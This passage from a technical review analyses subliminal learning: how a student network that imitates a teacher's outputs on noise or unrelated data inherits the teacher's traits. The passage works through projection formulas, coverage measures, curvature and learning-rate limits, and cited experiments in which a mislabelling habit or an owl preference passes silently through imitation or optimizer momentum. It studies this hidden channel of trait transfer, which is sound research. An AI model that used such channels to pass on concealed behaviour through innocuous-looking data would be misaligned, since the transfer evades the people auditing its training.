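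Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, replaced the raw inputs with the gradients of a wide network at its starting weights, which turns the result into the one derived above. They project an "oracle" weight change, one that would make the student match the training targets everywhere, rather than the teacher's own displacement. They assume the student is expressive enough for such a change to exist. The teacher can then have any weights or architecture. If the teacher is lazy and shares the student's starting weights, its displacement is itself such a change, so the student moves toward the teacher's weights as well as its outputs.

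A wide student can also learn from a teacher's hidden units. *Analysis of Knowledge Transfer in Kernel Regime* (Panahi, Rahbar and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-layer student whose loss combines the true labels with an imitation term for each hidden unit. The student's outputs converge to a weighted average of the labels and the prediction implied by the teacher's units. The gap shrinks as a sum of decaying exponentials, each with its own rate, and a heavier weight on the teacher raises the lower bound on those rates. The theorem assumes that the student's hidden units start very close to the teacher's. The paper notes that the theorem's conditions become hard to verify in the limit of pure imitation, which is the case that matters for subliminal learning.

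For a linear student with arbitrary starting weights $w_0$, *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) gives the end point as $w_0+P(w_*-w_0)$, where $w_*$ are the teacher's weights and $P$ is the projection onto the span of the data. The weights keep their starting values in directions outside that span. If the student can move only within a restricted subspace, the projection is onto the part of the data span that this subspace can express. The paper uses the theorem to interpret experiments on mathematical reasoning, where the training data are clearly related to the skill.

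Phuong and Lampert, like Ji and Zhu, measured success on new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. The projection formula does not require this and also applies to noise images and auxiliary outputs. In those cases, however, a good match on the imitation data does not imply a good match on the task.

### The visible share of a trait

Coverage is the extent to which the imitated outputs reveal the weight directions that matter for a trait. Zhang and Chen turn it into a number, the cross-task susceptibility $\chi$. They first compute the displacement that the imitated outputs reveal,

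$$\Delta_{\text{vis}}=J^\top(JJ^\top+\rho I)^{-1}J\Delta_T.$$

Apart from the small constant $\rho$, typically $10^{-6}$, this is the projection $P\Delta_T$. The constant keeps the calculation stable by multiplying the component along each eigenvector by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\rho)$. They then take the gradient $u$ of a measure of the trait and compare the effects of the visible and the full displacement on that measure:

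$$\chi=\frac{u^\top\Delta_{\text{vis}}}{u^\top\Delta_T}.$$

The answer depends heavily on the trait. In the two-weight network, the visible displacement is $(1,1)$, which has 45 per cent of the length of the teacher's. The susceptibility can nevertheless take very different values:

| Output that measures the trait | Change in the teacher | Change in the student | $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
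| $a$ | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| $a-b$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A negative value means that imitation moves the student away from the teacher's trait. Zhang and Chen also report the length of the visible displacement, which cannot indicate whether the student moves away from the trait.

They applied the measure to their test with swapped labels for trousers and sandals. Each network had ten outputs for digits and ten for Fashion-MNIST clothing, and the student copied the teacher's digit outputs on 5,000 images. Here $\Delta_T$ is the difference in weights between the mislabelled teacher and a control teacher that had the same further training with correct labels. Networks trained on correct labels did not confuse trousers and sandals, so any confusion in the student came from the teacher.

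The ordinary network was a perceptron with one hidden layer of four units. The quantum circuit's weights are the settings of its gates. The transfer ratio is the student's confusion rate divided by the teacher's.

| Network | Weights | $\chi$ from 16 images | $\chi$ from 5,000 images | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow perceptron | 3,240 | 0.11 | 0.45 ± 0.17 | 0.41 ± 0.16 |
| Quantum network | 540 | 0.73 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |
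| Two convolutional networks | 390 and 760 | near 0 | not reported | near 0 |

The susceptibility ranks the networks correctly, but its main values of 0.11 and 0.73 come from only 16 images. Sixteen images with ten outputs each give at most 160 constraints, which can reveal up to 30 per cent of the quantum network's weight directions but only 5 per cent of the perceptron's. So some of the difference between the two values comes from the small sample. With all 5,000 images, both values rise close to the observed transfer ratios.

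The close match is encouraging, but it rests on five runs per network, and the perceptron's values have wide error bars. The theory also does not predict that the susceptibility and the transfer ratio will be equal. The susceptibility describes a first-order change in a smooth measure, while the transfer ratio counts images that change category, so a small change in scores might flip many images or none.

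Even with 50,000 constraints on 3,240 weights, the digit outputs reveal less than half of the relevant displacement in the perceptron. The rest may well be in its output layer, where fifty weights serve only the clothing outputs and don't affect any digit output. A network can swap two labels largely by changing such weights. The quantum network has no separate weights for clothing, since all 20 outputs come from measurements of the same circuit. Zhang and Chen suggest more broadly that an ordinary network can route two tasks through different hidden units, while the circuit's gates mix everything together. The convolutional networks are about as small as the quantum one, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

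A student can recover far more from auxiliary outputs on noise. In Zhang and Chen's test of a perceptron with 128 hidden units, the student copied six auxiliary outputs on 102,400 noise images, and the susceptibility was 0.93. It was 1.00 for a quantum network in a similar test. The trait in both tests was the ability to classify digits.

These values describe what a very long run could recover in the linearized model, so they can overstate what a short run recovers. With $\rho=10^{-6}$, a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 counts as 99.9 per cent visible, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would cover less than 10 per cent of the distance along it in 10,000 steps. The estimate also relies on slopes at the shared start, which become unreliable if the teacher moves far enough away.

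### How coverage grows with the number of queries

Each new imitation input adds rows to $J$, which can enlarge its row space but never shrink it. In the linearized model, the student's end point therefore gets closer to the teacher's weights or stays where it is. A single input usually adds little. Ji and Zhu found that the gradient on one input is nearly perpendicular to the weight change the student has to learn, and that many inputs together are needed to approximate that change well.

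Brockers and colleagues measured this growth in digit networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Their standard student made five passes, copying ten auxiliary outputs on 60 batches of 1,000 noise images in each. They varied the number of outputs and the number of images per pass, and averaged the results over 20 random starts.

With a single auxiliary output, the student's accuracy rose with the number of noise images to a peak of about 83 per cent. One output can convey this much because its gradient changes with each image's bright pixels and the hidden units they activate. With 1,000 noise images per pass, adding auxiliary outputs raised accuracy only to about 29 per cent, where it levelled off. All the auxiliary outputs for an image depend on the same hidden units, so adding outputs cannot replace adding new images.

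The plateau may come partly from too few training steps, as well as from limited coverage. At the standard batch size, 1,000 images per pass allow only one step per pass, or five in the whole run, compared with 300 for the standard student. Even if the images revealed everything, the student would learn only the strongest directions in five steps. Brockers and colleagues attribute the plateau to a noisy gradient. Training on the same 1,000 images for many more steps could separate these explanations.

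The linear account also does not predict that, with a single output, accuracy would decline after its peak as the number of images grew further. Phuong and Lampert proved that for their linear classifiers more data always reduces the expected disagreement with the teacher, but their proof concerns test inputs like the training inputs. The two-weight example shows that a trait can get worse while the weights get closer to the teacher's, which might explain the decline. The decline might also come from changes in the Jacobian over a longer run, since more images mean more steps. The published curve does not distinguish between these explanations.

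### Why noise can work better than real digits

Li and colleagues trained students to copy 20 auxiliary outputs on five kinds of image: uniform noise, Gaussian noise, real MNIST digits, digits with shuffled pixels, and a uniform grey image. Both kinds of noise gave higher accuracy on test digits than real digits did. The shuffled digits and the grey image did worse still or failed.

Repeating the grey image adds no new rows to the Jacobian, so imitation places at most 20 constraints on the student's roughly 80,000 weights.

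For the other inputs, Li and colleagues propose that noise acts as a "broadband probe". Noise varies independently in every pixel and so excites all the hidden units, whereas real digits resemble one another and excite a narrower set of directions. They argue that important parts of the kernel between the imitation images and the test digits are then close to zero.

The first half of this explanation fits the projection result, but the second half is hard to accept because real digits should have more in common with test digits than random noise does. The eigenvalues may offer a better explanation. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel, so similar images give similar gradients. A set of digits would then have a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, like the outputs $a+b$ and $a+1.1b$ in the small network. Two noise images of 784 pixels are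 nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. A set of noise images should therefore have more even eigenvalues, and a training run of ordinary length would recover more directions. If this is right, much longer training on real digits should close part of the gap.

Breadth alone cannot explain the results, because the shuffled digits did worse than the real ones. Shuffling every image's pixels in the same way does not change the set's variety, and shuffling each image differently increases it. Either way, shuffling removes the resemblance to the test digits, which suggests that resemblance helps too.

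The best kind of noise also depends on the network. Brockers and colleagues found that independent pixel noise did not reliably activate the convolutional features of their convolutional students. Perlin noise, a smooth random texture in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, gave higher accuracy at two of the scales they tried. These students shared only their output layers with a perceptron teacher, so the projection formula does not apply to them directly.

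## How far the teacher can move before the linear argument fails

The projection formula assumes that the Jacobian stays at its starting value. In a real network, the Jacobian changes as the weights move, and the teacher's weights have to move for it to learn anything. The formula's error therefore tends to grow with the teacher's displacement, and beyond some distance even the direction of the student's first step can be wrong.

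### The second-order term

For each imitated output $f_i$, let $H_i$ be its Hessian at the shared start. This is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each slope changes as each weight moves. With the next term of the Taylor expansion, the gap between teacher and student before imitation becomes

$$g_i \approx J_i\Delta_T+\tfrac12\,\Delta_T^\top H_i\,\Delta_T.$$

Let $q$ be the vector with entries $\Delta_T^\top H_i\Delta_T$. The student's first step is still $\eta J^\top g$, so its inner product with the teacher displacement is

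$$\Delta_T^\top\Delta_S\approx\eta\Big(\|J\Delta_T\|^2+\tfrac12\,(J\Delta_T)^\top q\Big).$$

The first term is the square from the one-step proof, and the second can have either sign. Doubling the displacement multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 8, so a negative second term that hardly matters for a short displacement can make their sum negative for a long one.

A bound on the curvature gives a safe distance. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the Jacobian by at most $Md$. The true gap then differs from $J\Delta_T$ by at most $\tfrac12M\|\Delta_T\|^2$. Let $\sigma=\|J\Delta_T\|/\|\Delta_T\|$, the change in the imitated outputs per unit of distance in the teacher's direction. The first step must point toward the teacher if

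$$\|\Delta_T\|<\frac{2\sigma}{M}.$$

The limit depends on the direction the teacher moves in as well as on the network. If the teacher moves mostly in directions that barely affect the imitated outputs, $\sigma$ is small and the linear argument is guaranteed only over a shorter distance. Poor coverage therefore shortens this distance as well as hiding part of the displacement.

### One weight and a squared output

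As an example, consider a network with a single weight $w$ that starts at 1, where the imitated output is $w^2$. The slope at the start is 2 and the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the safe distance is $2\cdot2/2=2$. The teacher trains on some other output, and its weight can end at any value. The student then imitates the teacher's $w^2$ with a squared loss and small steps.

| Teacher's weight | Imitated output | Student's final weight | Distance to teacher, before and after |
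|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.2, then 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5, then 1 |
| −3 | 9 | 3 | 4, then 6 |

All three students copy the output perfectly, but only the first reaches its teacher.

The second student moves in the right direction but covers only a third of the distance. It stops at $w = 0.5$, where its output already matches the teacher's. Small steps could not carry it past zero in any case, because the gradient of its loss contains the factor $w$ and so vanishes as $w$ approaches zero.

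The third student moves the wrong way from the start. To first order, moving the teacher's weight by −4 lowers the output by 8, but the second-order term adds 16. The output therefore rises by 8, and the student raises its weight to match. For a teacher at −1, which has moved by the safe distance of 2, the two terms cancel and the student does not move.

Coverage cannot explain these failures. The network has only one weight and the imitated output depends on it, so there are no hidden directions at the start. If both networks were exactly linear, the student would fully recover every teacher displacement.

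How much the failures matter depends on the trait. Neither the second nor the third student acquires a negative weight, but both acquire the teacher's value of $w^4$ exactly, even though one of them ends up 6 away from its teacher. Real networks have similar symmetries, since swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves every output unchanged. Two networks can therefore be far apart in weight space and still compute the same function.

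### The lazy-training criterion

Chizat and colleagues derive a test for laziness by comparing two effects of one small step of gradient descent. The step lowers the loss $L$ by a fraction of about $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2/L$. It changes the Jacobian by a fraction of at most $\eta\|\nabla L\|\,\|H\|/\|J\|$, where $\|H\|$ and $\|J\|$ measure the largest curvature and the largest slope in any direction. Training is lazy if the first fraction is much larger than the second. For a squared loss, this holds when

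$$\kappa=\|g\|\,\frac{\|H\|}{\|J\|^2}\ll1.$$

In imitation, $g$ is the initial gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's. With one weight, $\kappa$ is the fraction by which the slope changes over the distance a linearized student must move. That distance is the gap divided by the slope, and multiplying it by $\|H\|/\|J\|$ gives $\kappa$. For the three teachers in the table, $\kappa$ is 0.18, 0.375 and 4. Linearized students would stop at 0.82, 0.625 and 5, while the true values are 0.8, 0.5 and 3.

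Rescaling a network can make it lazy because $\kappa$ is inversely proportional to the square of the slope. Multiplying the output by 100 multiplies the curvature by 100 and the squared slope by 10,000, so for the same gap $\kappa$ falls to a hundredth of its previous value. Increasing the width can have a similar effect.

A small $\kappa$ is sufficient for lazy training but, as Chizat and colleagues note, not necessary. For example, if the output is $w+100v^2$ and $v$ starts at 0, the curvature is 200, so $\kappa$ can be huge. But the slope in $v$ is zero, so gradient descent never moves $v$ and training follows the linearized path exactly.

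The criterion has a more serious limitation for subliminal learning because it describes the student's training and not the teacher's. A teacher at −0.8 produces the same output as a teacher at 0.8, so the gap is the same and $\kappa$ is 0.18 for both. In both cases the student stays close to its linearized path and stops at 0.8. If the student's training is lazy, its behaviour can be predicted from the teacher's outputs, but the student recovers the teacher's displacement only if the teacher also stayed close to its own linearized path.

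Small errors can also build up over a long run. Chizat and colleagues bound the difference between real and linearized outputs, relative to the initial gap, by about $K^2\kappa$, where $K$ is roughly the number of steps. In *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023) reduce this bound to about $3K\kappa$. For 300 steps, the factor multiplying $\kappa$ falls from 90,000 to 900. They also prove, using a model with one weight and a quadratic output from the same family as the example above, that the linear growth with training time cannot be improved in general.

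Even the better bound guarantees an error below 10 per cent over 300 steps only if $\kappa$ is below about 0.0001. This bound describes the worst case and assumes a squared loss, infinitely small steps and outputs without kinks. The digit networks usually have ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, and train with Adam, so direct measurement is more informative for them.

### The first step in the digit network

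*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) compares each student's actual first update, $J^\top g$, with the linear prediction, $J^\top J\Delta_T$, on the usual digit network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The teachers trained for one, five or ten passes over the digits, with 20 teacher–student pairs for each length.

As the teacher displacement grew, the cosine between the actual and predicted updates fell from 0.98 to 0.87, which means the angle between them rose from about 11 degrees to about 30. However, the part of the update along the teacher displacement stayed within 1 per cent of the prediction for all three lengths of training, so nearly all of the error was perpendicular to that displacement.

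In the formula above, this means that $(J\Delta_T)^\top q$ was close to zero. With a single imitated output, the second-order change must either reinforce or oppose the first-order change. Over thousands of noise images, it can reinforce the first-order change on some and oppose it on others, and in this network these effects evidently cancelled. The sign of the inner product is therefore much more robust here than the worst case suggests. The sideways error can still affect the trait, and Madl's comparison covers only the first update, before the student has moved.

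### Sweeps of the teacher's learning rate

Zhang and Chen tested the effect of moving the teacher farther over full training runs, in an ordinary digit network and a simulated quantum circuit. They changed how far the teacher's weights moved by varying only its learning rate, keeping the number of training passes fixed.

| Setting | Ordinary network | Quantum circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 128 hidden units, 6 auxiliary outputs | 10 qubits, depth 4, 6 auxiliary outputs |
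| Teacher's training | 3 passes over 5,000 digits | 3 passes over 5,000 digits |
| Student's training | 10 passes of 200 fresh noise batches | 10 passes of 200 fresh noise batches |
| Type of noise | Uniform, from −1 to 1 | Normalized Gaussian vectors |
| Student's learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

Each point on the curves averages five runs. In both families, the student's accuracy on digits first rises and then falls as the teacher's displacement grows. Over most of the range, the student stays close to its teacher. At large displacements, the ratio of student accuracy to teacher accuracy also drops, so the teacher's own loss of accuracy does not fully explain the student's decline.

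Zhang and Chen attribute the rise to a stronger signal. A teacher that has barely moved has learned little, and its auxiliary outputs hardly differ from the student's. They attribute the fall to the breakdown of the linear approximation. The Jacobian changes along the path, and many different displacements produce similar auxiliary outputs, so the student can match those outputs while moving in directions unrelated to digits. The one-weight network fails in the same way, because 0.5 and −0.5 have the same square.

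The explanation is reasonable, but Zhang and Chen argue for it without measuring the Jacobian along the sweep. A fixed training budget could produce the same curve. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step, so over 2,000 steps at 0.0003, a weight in the ordinary student can move about 0.6. The teacher takes about 240 steps, so at learning rates above roughly 0.0025 its weights can move farther than the student's. The student might then fall short because it ran out of training steps.

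The final imitation loss would help separate the two explanations. If a student matches the auxiliary outputs but still fails on digits, training has moved it to the wrong weights, whereas a student with a large remaining loss may only need more steps.

A third explanation is that a higher learning rate also moves the teacher's digit output layer. Brockers and colleagues warn that transfer suffers if this layer changes a lot during training, because the student keeps the starting version of it.

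Zhang and Chen ran similar sweeps for their test with swapped clothing labels, in which the student copies only digit scores. In an ordinary network with two hidden layers, at large displacements, the teacher kept confusing trousers with sandals while the student's confusion dropped sharply. The quantum student followed its teacher over a wide range of displacements and failed only at extreme ones.

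For the ordinary network they give two reasons: the linear approximation breaks down, and the digit scores reveal a smaller share of the trait. The second is a loss of coverage, which can occur even in an exactly linear network if a higher learning rate moves the teacher in a direction less visible in those scores.

The value of $\|\Delta_T\|$ at which the linear argument fails varies between networks. When Zhang and Chen deepened the quantum circuit from 2 blocks to 6, the teacher displacement grew, mainly because there were more weights to move, but the ratio of student to teacher accuracy stayed between 0.95 and 0.97. This fits the safe distance derived above, which limits the displacement relative to slope and curvature.

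### Many steps near a shared start

So far the expansion has been around the shared start, which the student leaves after its first step. Li and colleagues instead expand the teacher's outputs around the student's current weights. Let $R_k$ be the displacement that still separates the student from the teacher after $k$ steps, and $J_k$ the Jacobian at the student's weights. The next step is then about $\eta J_k^\top J_kR_k$, and its inner product with $R_k$ is

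$$\eta\,\|J_kR_k\|^2\ge0.$$

The squared term appears again, even though the student is no longer at the starting point. The argument now relies on the student being close to the teacher, whereas the one-step proof relied on their shared start. Li and colleagues drop an error of order $\|R_k\|^2$ from the outputs, so the argument requires the remaining displacement to be short compared with $2\sigma_k/M$, where $\sigma_k$ is the value of $\sigma$ for $J_k$ and $R_k$. If it is, and the steps are small enough, every step brings the student closer to the teacher.

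In the one-weight network with a teacher at −0.5, the condition becomes $w+0.5<2w$, or $w>0.5$. This holds from the start until the student reaches 0.5, where the student stops.

Progress toward the teacher's weights does not guarantee progress on the trait, which Kitkana and Arora measured directly. At each step, they computed the gradient of the digit loss on 10,000 labelled images the teacher had not trained on, and took its inner product with the imitation gradient on the current batch of 1,024 noise images. A positive inner product means a small step of plain gradient descent on the noise also lowers the loss on digits.

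The weak alignment described earlier was highest at the start of training, when the loss on digits also fell fastest. Its mean cosine of 0.0075 had a standard deviation of only 0.0017 across the 100 runs, so a few outliers cannot account for it.

A rough calculation shows how such a weak alignment can add up. If the variation between steps were independent and normally distributed, a positive inner product on 78 per cent of steps would imply a mean about 0.77 standard deviations above zero, and the sum over 295 steps would be about 13 of its own standard deviations above zero. Some of the negative steps probably reflect the random choice of noise images, and that variation averages out.

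Kitkana and Arora's intervention, which cut accuracy to chance, also shows that the trait depends on only a small part of the imitation gradient. Removing a component whose cosine with the gradient is $c$ reduces the first-order fall in the imitation loss by a fraction $c^2$. At a cosine of 0.0075, that is less than 0.01 per cent, which explains why the imitation curves with and without the intervention look identical.

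However, the intervention was one-sided because it did not change the imitation gradient when the two gradients conflicted. The student therefore lost its helpful steps but kept the harmful ones, and its loss on digits rose markedly. Second-order effects may have contributed to the rise, since they remain when the first-order effect is zero. Removing the shared component at every step, whatever its sign, would give a cleaner estimate of how much of the learning is first-order. Kitkana and Arora limit their conclusion to this setup and allow that higher-order effects may dominate elsewhere.

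### Three parts of a student's step

Li and colleagues try to explain why the alignment lasts. They consider a teacher that has taken many steps, and ask how one imitation step on a noise image $x'$ changes the student's digit scores for a particular image $x$. The teacher's displacement is a sum of contributions from all its training steps. They split that sum according to whether the teacher was training on $x$ or on another image:

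$$\text{change}\approx-\eta\,\eta_T\Big[\sum_{x_t=x}MM^\top e_t+\sum_{x_t=x}MD_te_t+\sum_{x_t\ne x}MN_te_t\Big].$$

- $x_t$ is the image at the teacher's step $t$, and $e_t$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit scores at that step.
- $M$ is the part of the kernel that links the digit scores on $x$ with the auxiliary outputs on $x'$, at the student's current weights.
- $D_t$ comes from the drift of the Jacobian, meaning the difference between its value at the teacher's step $t$ and its value at the student's current weights.
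- $N_t$ links the auxiliary outputs on $x'$ with the digit scores on another training image.

The first sum contains the matrix $MM^\top$. The vector $-MM^\top e_t$ always has a non-negative inner product with $-e_t$, so it pushes the scores in a direction that would not have raised the teacher's loss on $x$ at that step. If the student's errors on $x$ resemble the teacher's early errors, the push helps the student too. Drift and interference have no such guarantee, so the account depends on the unproven assumption that both average out to zero over many steps.

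Drift can also be systematic. In the one-weight network, the student's slope falls steadily from 2 to 1 as its weight goes from 1 to 0.5. The error has the same sign at every step, so taking more steps does not average it out.

The assumption that interference averages to zero has a bigger problem. If $x$ is a test image, the teacher never trained on it, so the first two sums are empty. Everything the student learns about that image must come from the third sum, which is the interference. Yet Kitkana and Arora's student networks classified 55 per cent of test images correctly.

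The likely remedy is to group the teacher's steps by digit. Two images of a seven should have similar Jacobians and similar errors, so a teacher step on one should help the student with the other. Then only interference between different digits would need to cancel. Li and colleagues' argument for cancellation is about images of different classes, so this change keeps much of their account.

The formula also uses the teacher's whole displacement from the start and leaves out how far the student has already moved. This makes no difference at the first step, but later the student's own movement adds a fourth term, which reduces the push as the student approaches the teacher.

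In Li and colleagues' digit network, the imitation updates pointed weakly along the task's descent direction, whereas the updates of a student with different starting weights showed almost no such alignment. This confirms that the sum of the three parts is helpful, but not that drift and interference cancel, because the experiment did not measure the parts separately.

### How long two copies stay in one region

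The one-weight student fails to reach its teacher's weight when the teacher crosses to the other side of zero. With a teacher at −0.8, the student stops at 0.8. Both have an imitation loss of zero, but the loss rises to about 0.2 halfway between them, at $w=0$. Researchers who study linear mode connectivity look for barriers like this rise in real networks. Two trained networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights.

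Whether two copies of a network are linearly connected depends on when they separate during training. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity*, a forum post, summarizes experiments that Frankle and colleagues published in 2020. They trained two copies of a network with different random seeds and measured the error along the line between their weights. Copies that separated at the random starting weights were not reliably connected, but copies that first shared a short period of training were. The period needed ranged from about 1.5 to 20 per cent of the training steps, depending on the architecture.

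The post conjectures that this connectivity explains why subliminal learning needs a shared start, but it reports no experiment testing this. The evidence is also indirect, because Frankle and colleagues' copies trained on the same task, whereas a teacher and its student train on different losses. Low loss along the line does not mean that the Jacobian stays constant there, either. Still, the timing suggests a difference between the two standard experiments. The digit networks separate at random weights, before the stable period begins, while the language models separate after pretraining, when two copies are more likely to remain in the same region.

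## Learning rate and optimizer

A student that stays in the same region as its teacher can still fail to approach it if its steps are too long or its optimizer changes their direction. Either failure can happen even in an exactly linear network.

### The step-size limit

Recall that in the linearized model, each imitation step multiplies the remaining difference in weights along an eigenvector of $J^\top J$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. That component shrinks if $\eta\lambda_i$ is between 0 and 2 and grows if it is above 2. As the learning rate rises, the direction with the largest eigenvalue crosses this limit first. Every step therefore reduces the distance if

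$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

unless the student already matches every imitated output.

In the two-weight network with imitated output $a+b$, the largest eigenvalue is 2, so the limit on the learning rate is 1. The teacher is at $(3,-1)$, and the student starts at a squared distance of 10 from it.

| Learning rate | Student after one step | Squared distance to teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) | 8.5 |
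| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 8 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 10 |
| 1.2 | (2.4, 2.4) | 11.92 |

At a rate of 1.2, the step still has a positive inner product with the teacher displacement, so the one-step theorem holds even though the student ends up farther from the teacher. If training continued at this rate, the gap in the imitated output would go from 2 to −2.8, then to 3.92. The imitation loss would nearly double at every step, so the failure would be easy to notice.

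A single successful step does not prove that the learning rate is safe. In the earlier example with 100 directions, one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are 1, so the limit is 0.02. At a rate of 0.03, a squared distance of 100 falls to 97.1 after one step because the 99 weak components shrink. It then rises to 103.6 after the second step because growth in the strong direction now exceeds the shrinkage in the weak ones.

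With small batches, the limit applies to each batch's own Jacobian. If the student copies exact output values, the teacher's weights fit every batch, and no step below that batch's limit can increase the student's distance from the teacher. Training on sampled tokens instead adds noise. If every step uses fresh samples, the student ends up fluctuating around the teacher's position in each visible direction, with a variance of about $\eta s^2/(2\lambda_i)$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise. A lower learning rate reduces this variance. But if training reuses a fixed dataset, every pass repeats the same sampling errors, and a lower rate cannot average them out. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, students trained on full probabilities recovered the teacher's activation vector almost exactly with a few hundred examples, while students trained on sampled tokens stayed well short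 of it even with tens of thousands.

The limit also determines how much plain gradient descent can learn in a fixed number of steps, so a few very steep directions can slow learning in all the others. Just below the highest safe rate, $k$ steps recover about 63 per cent of the teacher's movement in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}/(2k)$, and less in directions with smaller eigenvalues. A run of 300 steps therefore recovers little of the movement in directions with eigenvalues well below 1/600 of the largest.

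### Rates above the limit in real networks

In a real network, the eigenvalues change during training, so a learning rate above the initial limit does not always make training diverge. In one example, the network's output is $a\cdot b$, and the teacher and student both start at $(2, 0.1)$. The teacher then moves to $(2,0)$, where its output is 0. At the student's starting point, $J^\top J$ has one positive eigenvalue, $a^2+b^2=4.01$, which gives a limit of about 0.5. The student trains at a rate of 0.6, which is above this limit.

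| Steps | $a$ | $b$ | Output | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 3.51 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 2.74 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 2.38 |
| End | 1.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.36 |

The loss first rises to eight times its starting value. Meanwhile the oscillation lowers the eigenvalue $K$, and once $K$ is below $2/0.6\approx3.33$, the learning rate is below the linear limit $2/K$ and training converges. With output $f$ and learning rate $\eta$, each step changes $K$ by $\eta f^2(\eta K-4)$, so $K$ falls as long as the learning rate is below $4/K$, twice the linear limit. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues analysed a model of this kind in 2020 and called the effect the catapult mechanism. They also found it in practical networks, which settled in flatter regions of the loss after the initial rise.

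In imitation, this effect can move the student farther from its teacher without showing in the final loss. The student started 0.1 away from its teacher and ended 0.46 away, even though it matched the imitated output perfectly. With very small steps, it would have ended only 0.0025 away. The large rate moved $a$ from 2 to 1.54, although the teacher never changed $a$. Any trait that depends on $a$ would now differ between the two.

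A rate that is safe at the start can also become unsafe later. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that under full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$. It then stays near that value, a regime they called the edge of stability. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. For squared-error loss with small imitation errors, this Hessian is close to $J^\top J$, so the limit is the one derived above.

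Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why training does not diverge there. As the weights oscillate along the steepest direction, the third-order term of the loss pushes them toward lower curvature, as in the $a\cdot b$ network. In 2024, Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived an equation for the weights' path with the oscillations averaged out, and extended it to an adaptive optimizer. In these accounts, the averaged path combines ordinary descent with a drift that limits curvature. The one-step theorem covers only the descent.

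It is unclear how much this matters for subliminal learning. The theory is best developed for full-batch training, but the digit and number experiments use small batches, whose noise usually keeps the curvature lower. Measuring the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian during imitation would show whether the student reaches the edge of stability.

### Sign steps and Adam

The inner-product guarantee also assumes that the student moves along the gradient. Suppose the imitated output is $3a+b$, the student starts at $(a,b)=(0,0)$, and the teacher displacement is $(1,-2)$. The teacher's output is 1, so the student must raise its own output. The direction of steepest descent is $(3,1)$, and its inner product with the teacher displacement is $3-2=1$.

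An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry moves along $(1,1)$ instead. The inner product is then $1-2=-1$, so the step moves away from the teacher. It still lowers the imitation loss because it raises the imitated output.

Longer training does not correct this. Gradient descent ends at $(0.3,0.1)$ and reduces the squared distance from 5 to 4.9. Sign steps that shrink over time end at $(0.25,0.25)$, where the imitated output also equals 1, but the squared distance rises to 5.625.

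Adam's first step is almost exactly a sign step. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step, each average reflects only one gradient, so the ratio is approximately 1 or −1, depending on the gradient's sign. Later, the ratio depends on how consistent the gradient has been, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move as fast as one with a large gradient.

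If the scales stay fixed, part of the guarantee survives. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with the positive factor by which the optimizer multiplies each gradient entry. The student's step is $\eta DJ^\top J\Delta_T$, and

$$\Delta_T^\top D^{-1}\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge0.$$

The step points toward the teacher if we measure angles with an inner product that divides each weight's contribution by its scale. In the example, the sign step corresponds to scales of $\tfrac13$ and 1, and the weighted inner product is $3\cdot1-2=1$, which is positive. If the teacher took one step with the same scales $D$, a small imitation step cannot raise the teacher's loss to first order. But Adam computes its scales from each network's own gradients, so there is no reason to expect a teacher trained on digits and a student trained on noise to have the same scales.

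The choice of optimizer also changes the end point in the linearized model. SGD with momentum adds up past gradients, so its updates stay in the row space of $J$. If it converges, it reaches the projection $P\Delta_T$. Adam's updates can leave that space, as the direction $(1,1)$ does here. The projection formula is therefore not exact for digit students trained with Adam, even if their networks behave linearly.

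### The signal stored in momentum

When the optimizer uses momentum, the weights do not contain everything the student has learned from imitation. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, trained pairs of small language models on number sequences. In each pair, one student's sequences came from an owl-biased teacher and the other's came from an unbiased model. Xu then copied parts of the owl student's training state into the other student and continued training both on data without the owl signal.

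Copying only Adam's first moment, its running average of gradients, did not immediately change the recipient's weights or outputs. Differences then grew over the following updates, even though these no longer used the owl data. Copying the weights and the first moment together reproduced nearly all of the later effect, but copying either alone did not. Plain SGD keeps no running average and applies each gradient directly to the weights.

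Later training also determined whether the stored signal raised or lowered the preference for owls. From the same state, three deliberately constructed continuations of training changed the owl score by an average of −0.658, 0.008 and 0.658. With ordinary continuations, the effect was positive in 29 cases and negative in 13. An inner product measured at one moment can therefore miss part of the signal and may not predict its eventual effect on behaviour. The score is a difference in log-likelihood after only a few updates, so these results do not show how often a finished student would name the owl.

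### Does subliminal learning need an adaptive optimizer?

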